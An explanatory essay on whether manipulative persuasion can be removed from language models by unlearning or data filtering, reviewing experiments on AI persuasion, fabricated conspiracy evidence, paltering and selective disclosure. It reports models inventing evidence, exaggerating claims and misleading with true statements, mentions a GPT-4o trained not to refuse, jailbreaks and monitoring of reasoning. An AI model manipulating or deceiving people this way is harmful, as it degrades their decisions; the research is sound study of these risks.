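# Can persuasion and manipulation be removed from a language model as knowledge?

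## What removal means, and what would have to be removed

Knowledge removal is a group of methods for making a language model ignorant of a chosen subject. Researchers have tried it on private data, copyrighted novels and hazardous technical material, such as the biology behind weapons, because nobody can talk a model into revealing something it does not know. Manipulative persuasion, propaganda and fraud are hazards too. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reviews experiments that leave little doubt that models can change people's minds in conversation. It is less clear whether a developer could remove that ability, or only its dishonest part. Persuading well takes ordinary language, facts about the subject and some sense of what the listener believes and wants, and a useful model needs all of these for honest work.

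### How a model learns, and how developers try to undo it

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large set of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in this text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months. The model learns grammar and geography without anyone writing them in as rules, because both help with prediction, and presumably it learns a good deal about how people win each other over for the same reason. In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and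 penalising ones they dislike.

Post-training can teach a model to refuse a request, but the ability to fulfil it usually stays in the weights. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusal. Removal is meant to eliminate the ability itself. One method, data filtering, takes documents or single tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) out of the training data before pre-training, so that the model never learns from them. Another, unlearning, changes the weights of a trained model.

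In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give unlearning two goals. The model should lose whatever knowledge or behaviour a chosen body of examples demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay where it was. The examples to lose make up the forget set; the examples on which the model should stay as good as before make up the retain set. One common method, gradient difference, works on both together by minimising

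−L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where L is the model's prediction error on each set, and α, the retain coefficient, fixes how much the developer cares about keeping the rest intact. The minus sign turns ordinary learning round, so that on the forget set the algorithm drives the error up. If the developer does only that, as Barez and colleagues note, the damage spreads to unrelated knowledge. Any wanted ability that disappears in the process is the retain cost. It tends to be high where there is entanglement, meaning that the unwanted material and the wanted material share internal structure.

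A forget set can hold only samples of the behaviour to be removed. A developer might collect ten thousand manipulative messages and hope that the model loses the ability to produce not only those messages but also others like them. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier work had targeted both skills and factual knowledge and had changed models' behaviour on the chosen inputs, but that few researchers had examined the effect on other inputs.

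Removed material can also come back after a small amount of further training, which is called relearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) used relearning as a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then tested it on the others. If the information had been removed from the weights, retraining on some facts should not help the model recall the rest. It did help with facts learned in pre-training, which suggests that the methods had mostly trained the models not to output the information.

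### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms similarly. It counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Some writers define persuasion more narrowly. For Simon, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, so it excludes manipulation.

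Propaganda is persuasion aimed at a public on behalf of a cause or a power. It is usually one-sided but not necessarily false. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population. Social engineering means tricking a person into giving access, information or money, for example by phishing, where a message imitates a trusted sender such as a bank. A playbook is a specific written procedure for running an influence operation or a fraud.

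None of these definitions depends on a special vocabulary. A bank clerk who has just discovered a breach can say "Your account is not safe, so move your savings today" as good advice. A thief can use the same words to get the savings moved into his own account. The thief is usually lying about the danger, but he could also say this knowing that someone really has broken into the account. The warning would then be true, and he would still be using it to steal the savings.

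Philosophers disagree about what makes the thief's version manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It also notes that some philosophers doubt any definition could cover every case. Shakespeare's Iago fits the trickery view because he leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Among supporters of this view, Claudia Mills requires that the manipulator know the reasons offered are bad, while others require only that they be bad.

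This disagreement affects how a developer would sort training text. On Mills's view, the developer would need to know what the writer believed, and on the rival view, whether the claims were true. Training documents seldom include either piece of information. A filter can probably find documents about manipulation easily, but documents that manipulate are harder to find, and many of them will also contain rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

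### Knowledge, skill and disposition

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that", which is knowing a fact, from "knowing how", which is being able to do something. Someone can recite every rule of chess and still play badly, and a good comedian may have no theory of jokes.

Language models require a third category, disposition. A model's knowledge is what it can state, its skill is what it can do, and its disposition is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, an old sales technique is to ask for a small favour before a large one. A model that can describe the technique and explain why it works has the knowledge. A model that can use it successfully in a live conversation has the skill. A model that starts using it unprompted on a customer who wants to cancel a subscription has the disposition, which is the one most people would complain about.

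*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The researchers measured propensity, or how often a model used manipulative cues, separately from efficacy, or how the conversations affected participants. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the covert goal, so any manipulative cues came from the model's own way of pursuing it. A control group read fixed information cards instead of talking to a model. This design can identify a model that manipulates often but badly, or one that rarely manipulates but does it very well when told to.

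Knowledge about persuasion is another separate category. El-Sayed and colleagues' study of harms covers a ready-made campaign message but not an explanation of which persuasive strategies exist. For removal methods, however, the explanation is the easier target. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as typically localised, as particular facts or patterns, whereas capabilities come from many pieces of knowledge working together and so are spread more widely through a model's weights.

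### How the question arose

The idea of removing manipulation from models came out of a broader proposal. Casper (2023), in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, argued that models for high-stakes uses should know what their work requires and little else. Casper reasoned that post-training corrects a model's outward behaviour but leaves most of its underlying mechanisms unchanged, so harmful abilities reappear when somebody finds a new jailbreak or trains the model a little further. A model without those abilities would be safer even against unforeseen failures.

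Casper's list of things to remove included facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty and manipulation. He added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, objected that a model's knowledge of coding does not reduce to a set of facts. So manipulation entered the discussion as a tendency. Casper also mentioned human psychology among the subjects that developers might want to keep out of some advanced models. That would remove far more, and a conversational assistant could hardly work well without it.

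Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, added the condition that has shaped the problem since, which is that models should stop being manipulative, ideally without losing their understanding of manipulation or their ability to notice it in a human. Dearnaley's example was a family of jailbreaks in which the user invents a dead grandmother to get sympathy and then forbidden information. A model with no idea of emotional manipulation would easily fall for these. Dearnaley thought that recognising deceit and deceiving are separate but overlapping skills, and that the basic facts about deceit are equally useful for both. Dearnaley therefore found it hard to see how filtering the training data could reduce a model's ability to deceive without also reducing its ability to recognise deceit, but thought some unlearning techniques were more promising.

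Fabien Roger, a co-author of the relearning test, came closer to treating persuasion as knowledge. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger worries partly that people will misuse models and partly that a badly misaligned AI, one with goals opposed to those of its developers, will try to take power. Lacking information would make this harder for the AI. Roger lists "known persuasion strategies" among the information worth removing, along with known jailbreaks and known classes of software vulnerability. Roger makes an exception for models that need the material for defence, including those that work on protecting people from persuasion.

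Roger thinks a model could probably work out persuasion strategies given enough time to think, whereas virology is very hard to rediscover from scratch. Removing the strategies would still help if developers monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The idea seems to be that a model that has to invent its tricks will do so where a monitor can read them. This is plausible for software flaws, which take long, explicit reasoning to find, but less convincing for persuasion, because a model may not need any visible reasoning to work out that people like praise.

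Roger also thinks that removing knowledge can remove skills, since a model that has lost Python's syntax cannot write Python code. The equivalent knowledge for persuasion is not obvious. A developer could delete the names and descriptions of persuasion techniques and leave the skill much as it was, while deleting the ordinary use of language to affect another person would leave little of the model. Roger accepts that removal cannot stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. A model that can help students with hacking exercises can also help criminals, and presumably one that can write a moving appeal for a real charity can write one for a fake charity.

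### Four tests of separability

The difficulties that these writers raise come down to four tests. An ability, or some part of one, is a good candidate for removal to the extent that:

1. The material sits in few documents, so that a developer can find it.
2. The model cannot rebuild it from what it keeps.
3. Removing it has a low retain cost.
4. It does not return cheaply, whether through a little further training or through a few lines in a prompt.

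A dangerous laboratory protocol is a fairly good candidate for removal. Its quantities, conditions and order of steps appear in a small number of papers and manuals, and they can't be derived from general chemistry. Hardly any ordinary user would miss them. If filtering has kept the protocol out of the training data entirely, a little further training on other subjects cannot restore it, and an attacker would have to supply the missing details.

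Removal may fail even in this case. A commenter on Casper's post, aog, pointed out that a model might assemble dangerous knowledge from individually harmless textbooks, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct a deleted synthesis route from the harmless chemistry it retains. Roger expects a similar problem with filtering. A filter has to remove enough to keep a large model from guessing the forbidden facts, but not so much that the model performs worse on neighbouring subjects. If someone pastes the protocol into the prompt, the model has it again, whatever the developer did to the training data.

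By comparison, removing the ability to flatter looks hopeless. Flattery is scattered through love letters, job applications, restaurant reviews, novels and thank-you notes, often in the same paragraph as sincere praise, so there is no separate body of text to filter out. Even filtering out every example would not help much, because flattery follows from knowledge that a model needs anyway: that people enjoy praise, that this user is proud of her garden, and how to phrase a compliment. If A and B together imply C, a developer who wants to remove C must also remove A or B, or else stop the model from drawing that one inference while it still draws others of the same kind.

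Removing knowledge of flattery would also badly damage abilities the model should keep. A tutor encouraging a nervous pupil needs nearly everything that a flatterer needs, and differs mainly in meaning what he says. Removal could also make the model less safe. Barez and colleagues observe that removing a detailed understanding of security flaws can leave a model unable to recognise such flaws in new settings, and a model with no grasp of flattery might likewise fail to notice when a user was flattering it. Two or three examples in a prompt would probably be enough to restore the removed knowledge.

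That conclusion about flattery rests on reasoning alone, and experiments could overturn parts of it. It also concerns the skill of flattering, not the disposition to flatter. A developer who wants a model that does not flatter its users might leave the skill in place and try to remove only the disposition. The disposition is a smaller target and may have a different origin, since post-training rewards answers that people like, and people like to hear that they are right.

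## What makes a model persuasive: facts, instructions and training

The largest experiments on the subject suggest that removing techniques such as flattery would leave much of a model's persuasive ability in place, because models seem to change opinions mainly by supplying facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model that had been told which side to argue, and rated it again. The 707 statements covered subjects from housing to national security.

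A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on the scale, and it was 9.4 points in the average condition. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them almost three points more.

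### What raised the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues compared models, instructions and kinds of training, and varied how much information the model had about its listener. Some of these factors increased persuasiveness much more than others.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
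| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, across a range from half a billion parameters (adjustable weights) to the biggest commercial systems of May 2025. Among models of different sizes that the researchers had given identical post-training, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points. Size made no reliable difference among commercial models, whose developers use their own undisclosed post-training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. They treat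 the two versions as equal in scale, so the later one was presumably more persuasive because it was trained to use its knowledge differently.

Each model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The plainest was just "Be as persuasive as you can". Others described methods from research on political persuasion, such as telling stories or pointing out that most people agree. The instruction to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain request. Two well-known psychological strategies did worse than the plain request: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

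Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these strategies may fail only when a machine uses them, perhaps because people find a machine less empathic. Deep canvassing also begins with listening, which leaves less time for persuasion in a nine-minute chat. It is still surprising that describing a respected technique to a model could make it less persuasive. The plain request to persuade, without any technique, had nearly four-fifths of the effect of the best instruction.

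Personal information helped very little, adding no more than one point in any version. In the simplest version, the researchers put the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt. In more elaborate versions, they used these in training, along with details such as age, ideology and party. A model without this information still receives everything the participant types and may get most of what it needs from that, so the result does not show that a persuader can ignore its listener. How far the model then relies on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, is a separate question.

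### Picking the most persuasive of twelve replies

The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples to imitate. They used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models' claims more accurate, but any gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

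The second, reward-model selection, worked much better on the open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Collect 56,283 persuasive conversations, with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. Train a version of GPT-4o on them, so that it can read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion will move. This is the reward model.
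3. In a new conversation, have the persuading model write 12 different replies to the participant's latest message (20 in the third experiment).
4. Have the reward model score all of them, and send only the one with the highest score.
5. Do the same again at the next turn.

With this help, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies to any one message are so alike that choosing among them makes little difference.

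The selection doesn't change Llama's weights. Llama could already write the better replies but didn't do so every time. To remove this ability, a developer would have to make even the best of a dozen attempts unpersuasive, not only the typical one. The result is a little less impressive for a small model, though, because the judge was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of real conversations. An attacker repeating the method would need a similar judge, which removing knowledge from Llama would not affect.

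The failure of fine-tuning on 9,000 excellent examples is also some evidence that persuasive ability does not come from a special stock of examples. But these models had already been trained on a large part of the internet, and adding examples to such a model shows little about what would happen if a developer removed all such examples.

### Claim density

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "The council built 200 homes last year" counts as one, but "everyone deserves a decent home" does not. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. GPT-4o's counts on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

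Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instruction to use facts raised the newer GPT-4o's claims per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25. Reward-model selection also added about one claim in the open models, although the reward model's only target was opinion change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models alone.

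Most of the claims were true, with 81% scoring above the midpoint of an accuracy scale, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that accuracy may fall because a model that keeps adding claims runs out of reliable ones and continues with weaker material.

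If so, the falsehoods are a by-product and add little to the model's persuasiveness. The researchers checked this by telling one large open model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. The check was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Combining the most effective settings produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Those conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

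### AI against debaters and canvassers

People can also argue from facts, but they have to type them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The models were given the instruction that had worked best in the earlier work, which was to provide information.

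Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to a neutral chat, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points.

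To close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and length worked better. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models answered almost at once with about 294. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the slowed models nearly 12 points lower on both strength of argument and how much they had learned, and about 7 points lower on how understood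 they felt.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the constraint at random. But it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, since a short reply has less room for examples, answers to objections and polite acknowledgement as well as for claims. The researchers did find that claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, and that AI had no clear remaining advantage over people once they accounted for claim density.

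The number of claims alone doesn't explain how persuasive the debaters were. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed models made about twelve and were no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims was evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose or placed their claims better. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or open questions also did as well as those who said they had relied on facts.

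Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A listener who cannot check a claim during the conversation may treat it as fact.

### Getting people to act

Opinion ratings are convenient, but they don't measure actions such as the vote or signature a campaigner usually wants, or the payment a fraudster wants. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the share donated by 6.6 percentage points, and an AI model increased it by 21.3 points. The model again had informational instructions, in this case to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

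In another set of experiments, giving facts about the issue was less effective than other strategies at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, talking to a persuasive AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The instruction to give facts was the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and commitment escalation, which leads a person from small agreements to larger ones, raised it by 20.6. A model free to choose among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

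The researchers found no correlation between how much a condition changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. But they compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. They also found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Presumably, people who already agree need encouragement to act more than they need further evidence.

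So facts about the issue are no longer the most effective strategy when the aim is action instead of opinion. This is a problem for the view that persuasion is mostly facts, and it is especially relevant to fraud. But the choice of strategy mattered less for signatures than for opinions. The worst of the eight strategies still had about two-thirds of the best one's effect on signing, so any particular technique accounts for a fairly small share of that effect. On opinions, the best strategy had more than ten times the effect of the worst, and some had no clear effect. The models also had descriptions of these techniques in their prompts, so removing sales manuals from the training data would not have kept the techniques from them.

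### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

None of this yet separates honest from dishonest persuasion. If misleading people required an ability that informing them did not, a developer might be able to remove that ability and keep the rest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing the two directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and assigned a model to argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence whichever side it argued.

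In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained not to refuse requests. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. OpenAI's safeguards hardly mattered. The ordinary version, which had them in place, tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so, and belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

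One participant was initially 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence. A second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the falsehoods, lowered it to 10%.

On average, the same model was about as good at misleading people as at informing them, and the researchers only had to reverse its instructions. The largest changes in belief somewhat favored the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. But participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and said they contained more new information.

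If promoting a conspiracy theory takes an ability that arguing against one doesn't, fabrication is the obvious candidate. The ordinary GPT-4o made false claims 22.8% of the time when promoting a theory and 4.5% of the time when arguing against one. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the model to invent claims and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims in support of conspiracies fell to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguing against conspiracies worked about as well as before.

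Part of the drop came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. A review of such conversations showed that it often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect. It could still mislead with true statements, a practice known as paltering. For example, a model might accurately describe a secret programme that a government once ran and let the listener conclude that the government is running another now.

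An accuracy instruction is easy to add, and in this experiment it did more against conspiracy theories than OpenAI's safeguards had. But whoever writes the prompt can leave it out. It also works only if the model can tell true claims from false ones. A model that had unlearned the history of real government conspiracies, for example, might be worse at promoting false ones, but it would probably also be worse at seeing what was wrong with them.

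The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of conversations. More often it argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

GPT-5.2 had not lost the ability to change minds, since it changed them in the direction it had been told not to. It differed from the other models in its disposition. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an honest assistant, because the model remained useful for correcting false beliefs, but it is less reassuring as protection against a determined attacker. The study did not include a copy of GPT-5.2 with its refusals trained away, which would be the natural test of that protection.

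### What a developer would have to remove

These experiments suggest that persuasion is a poor target for knowledge removal. Much of the measured effect on opinion comes from ordinary facts about the issue. A student writing an essay on rent control needs the same evidence as a lobbyist, and removing it would make the model useless to both. The loss of useful knowledge would grow with each issue, and the 2025 experiments alone covered 707.

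Removing named persuasion techniques would have a smaller downside, but the benefit also looks small. Two of the techniques made models less persuasive about politics than a plain request to persuade did. Those that helped with petitions can be described briefly enough to fit in a prompt. Instructions and post-training had larger effects, and both work on knowledge the model already has.

This argument has a serious gap because none of these researchers removed anything from a model. They compared conditions, and a comparison can only detect the effects of what differs between them. If every model in the experiments had a good general grasp of how to persuade people, that grasp would contribute to every result but explain none of the differences, so the experiments could not show how much it mattered. Simply asking the models to be persuasive may have worked so well because they had already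 learned persuasion thoroughly and needed no instructions on how to do it.

The evidence on claim density has a similar limitation. The researchers assigned instructions at random, so we can safely conclude that the instruction to use facts changed opinions more. The number of facts may not be the reason, because the instruction may also have changed the tone or structure of the argument. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion, 0.77, was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions to compare. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their later data why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

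If the second explanation is right, a model that could pick the right argument at once would need far fewer claims. Choosing which true thing to mention, and when, is a skill, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) depends on it completely. Researchers could test for that skill by training two models on the same facts, leaving persuasive writing out of one model's training data, and comparing how well the models argue. A large difference would show that part of persuasion can be separated from factual knowledge, but not that this part is the dishonest one.

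### Outside the paid conversation

Nearly all the evidence here comes from text chats between strangers, and researchers paid people to take part. In the comparison with human experts, the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most people would give a political campaign without being paid.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their contests over policy again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

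People may be more careful in public than in private. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts before and after a conversation with a model. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for one, what participants would post changed much less, even with the models that had raised private belief by 16 points or more. The participants did not publish their posts, but the result suggests that people who change their minds in a survey do not necessarily spread their new belief to others.

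Short chats may also understate the problem. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats relationship-seeking as a form of influence separate from persuasion and deception. It describes studies over longer periods in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. An AI companion could gain this kind of influence while making few checkable claims, and a model might learn how from users' approval instead of from text. Claim density and estimates of persuasion from a single conversation about policy would both be poor guides to this influence.

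AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations. Their effect probably depends heavily on how many people they reach, since the reach of online material varies far more than its persuasiveness. If an operator's model became half as persuasive, the operator could compensate by finding twice as many people willing to talk to it, though finding them may be the harder part.

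## Whether persuasion depends on understanding other minds

One argument that manipulation cannot be removed from a language model is based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A model needs this ability to manipulate people, but it also needs it to be a good tutor or assistant. On this view, a developer cannot remove the model's ability to manipulate without ruining it as an assistant.

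Nearly everyone agrees that useful models need some theory of mind, but it is less clear that manipulation requires it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinion, telling a model about its listener in advance made it only slightly more persuasive. Those experiments did not settle how much a persuader has to understand about the listener, but other researchers have since tested this more directly.

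### Predicting a mind and changing it

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the box" has not separated what Sally believes from what is true. In another version, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what Sam thinks is inside. Careful tests add control stories in which the character knows the truth, so that nobody can pass by always assuming the character is mistaken.

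As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski started the debate about language models in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed these tests without being trained for them. Other researchers soon found that the models gave wrong answers when the stories were changed slightly, which suggests that they had partly learned what the puzzles look like. Even a pass that didn't rely on this familiarity would be weak evidence that a model understands belief, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer about Sally without any idea of belief.

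The tests also only require the model to observe and predict. A persuader has to find out what someone thinks, work out which remark would change it, and then make that remark. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this planning theory of mind in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Their example is persuading someone to go vegan. A good persuader would ask whether the person cares about animals or the environment, or spends a lot of time cooking, before choosing an argument.

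Answering questions about a persuasive conversation falls somewhere between the two. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 dialogues written by a language model. GPT-4o identified what the persuader wanted 99% of the time, almost as often as people did, but the persuader's aim never changes. It scored only 50% on how inclined the other person was to agree, which shifts from turn to turn. People scored 85%, and guessing would have scored 33%. Yet GPT-4o judged whether a given strategy would be effective about as well as people did, at 98%. Apparently a model can contain a good deal of knowledge about tactics and still often misjudge how willing the other person is to agree.

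### A game of selective disclosure

Moore and colleagues built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies, and each may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. That makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The researchers arranged every game so that:

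- the target starts out preferring one proposal, say C;
- a target who knew all nine facts would choose B;
- a target who learned two particular facts, but not two others, would choose A, which is the one the persuader wants.

The persuader therefore has to tell part of the truth and keep quiet about the rest. This is very close to paltering, since the target ends up with a proposal that full information would have ruled out. It is also difficult to do by luck. If a persuader discloses facts at random n times, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

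P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that spoil the case. The bracketed term is the chance of disclosing both useful facts, given that both harmful facts were avoided. The result peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6.

The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the revealed condition, but had to ask or guess in the hidden condition. The target in the first experiment was a "rational bot", a program that chose whichever proposal best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. The bot answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only facts about the proposals could change its choice. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned values to human targets and paid them for choosing in line with those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

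The persuaders were people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders' success | o3's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People, assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People, assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People, own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People, own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

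When o3 had to discover the bot's beliefs and values for itself, it did no better than chance. It asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. Disclosing so many facts made it likely that o3 would reveal one that undermined its case.

Against people, o3 did well in the same condition, even though it asked fewer questions than before, averaging 0.4 per game in the second experiment. It had a clear lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition in all three experiments, but its lead in the hidden condition could be due to chance.

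### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had read the conversations with people. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets, but the same messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that people help the persuader by revealing what they care about, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment. People could also change their minds when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the researchers had programmed the bot to keep its earlier choice. That part of the difference comes from a rule of the game, not from rhetoric.

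But rhetoric probably mattered too. In one game, o3 told the bot that a policy's effect on safety was a massive "10-point swing", although the game gave no sizes for any effect. The bot could not take this into account, but a person might have. With people who held their own values, o3 also seems to have tried to change those values. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. It supplied about five facts per game, whether or not it could see what the target already knew.

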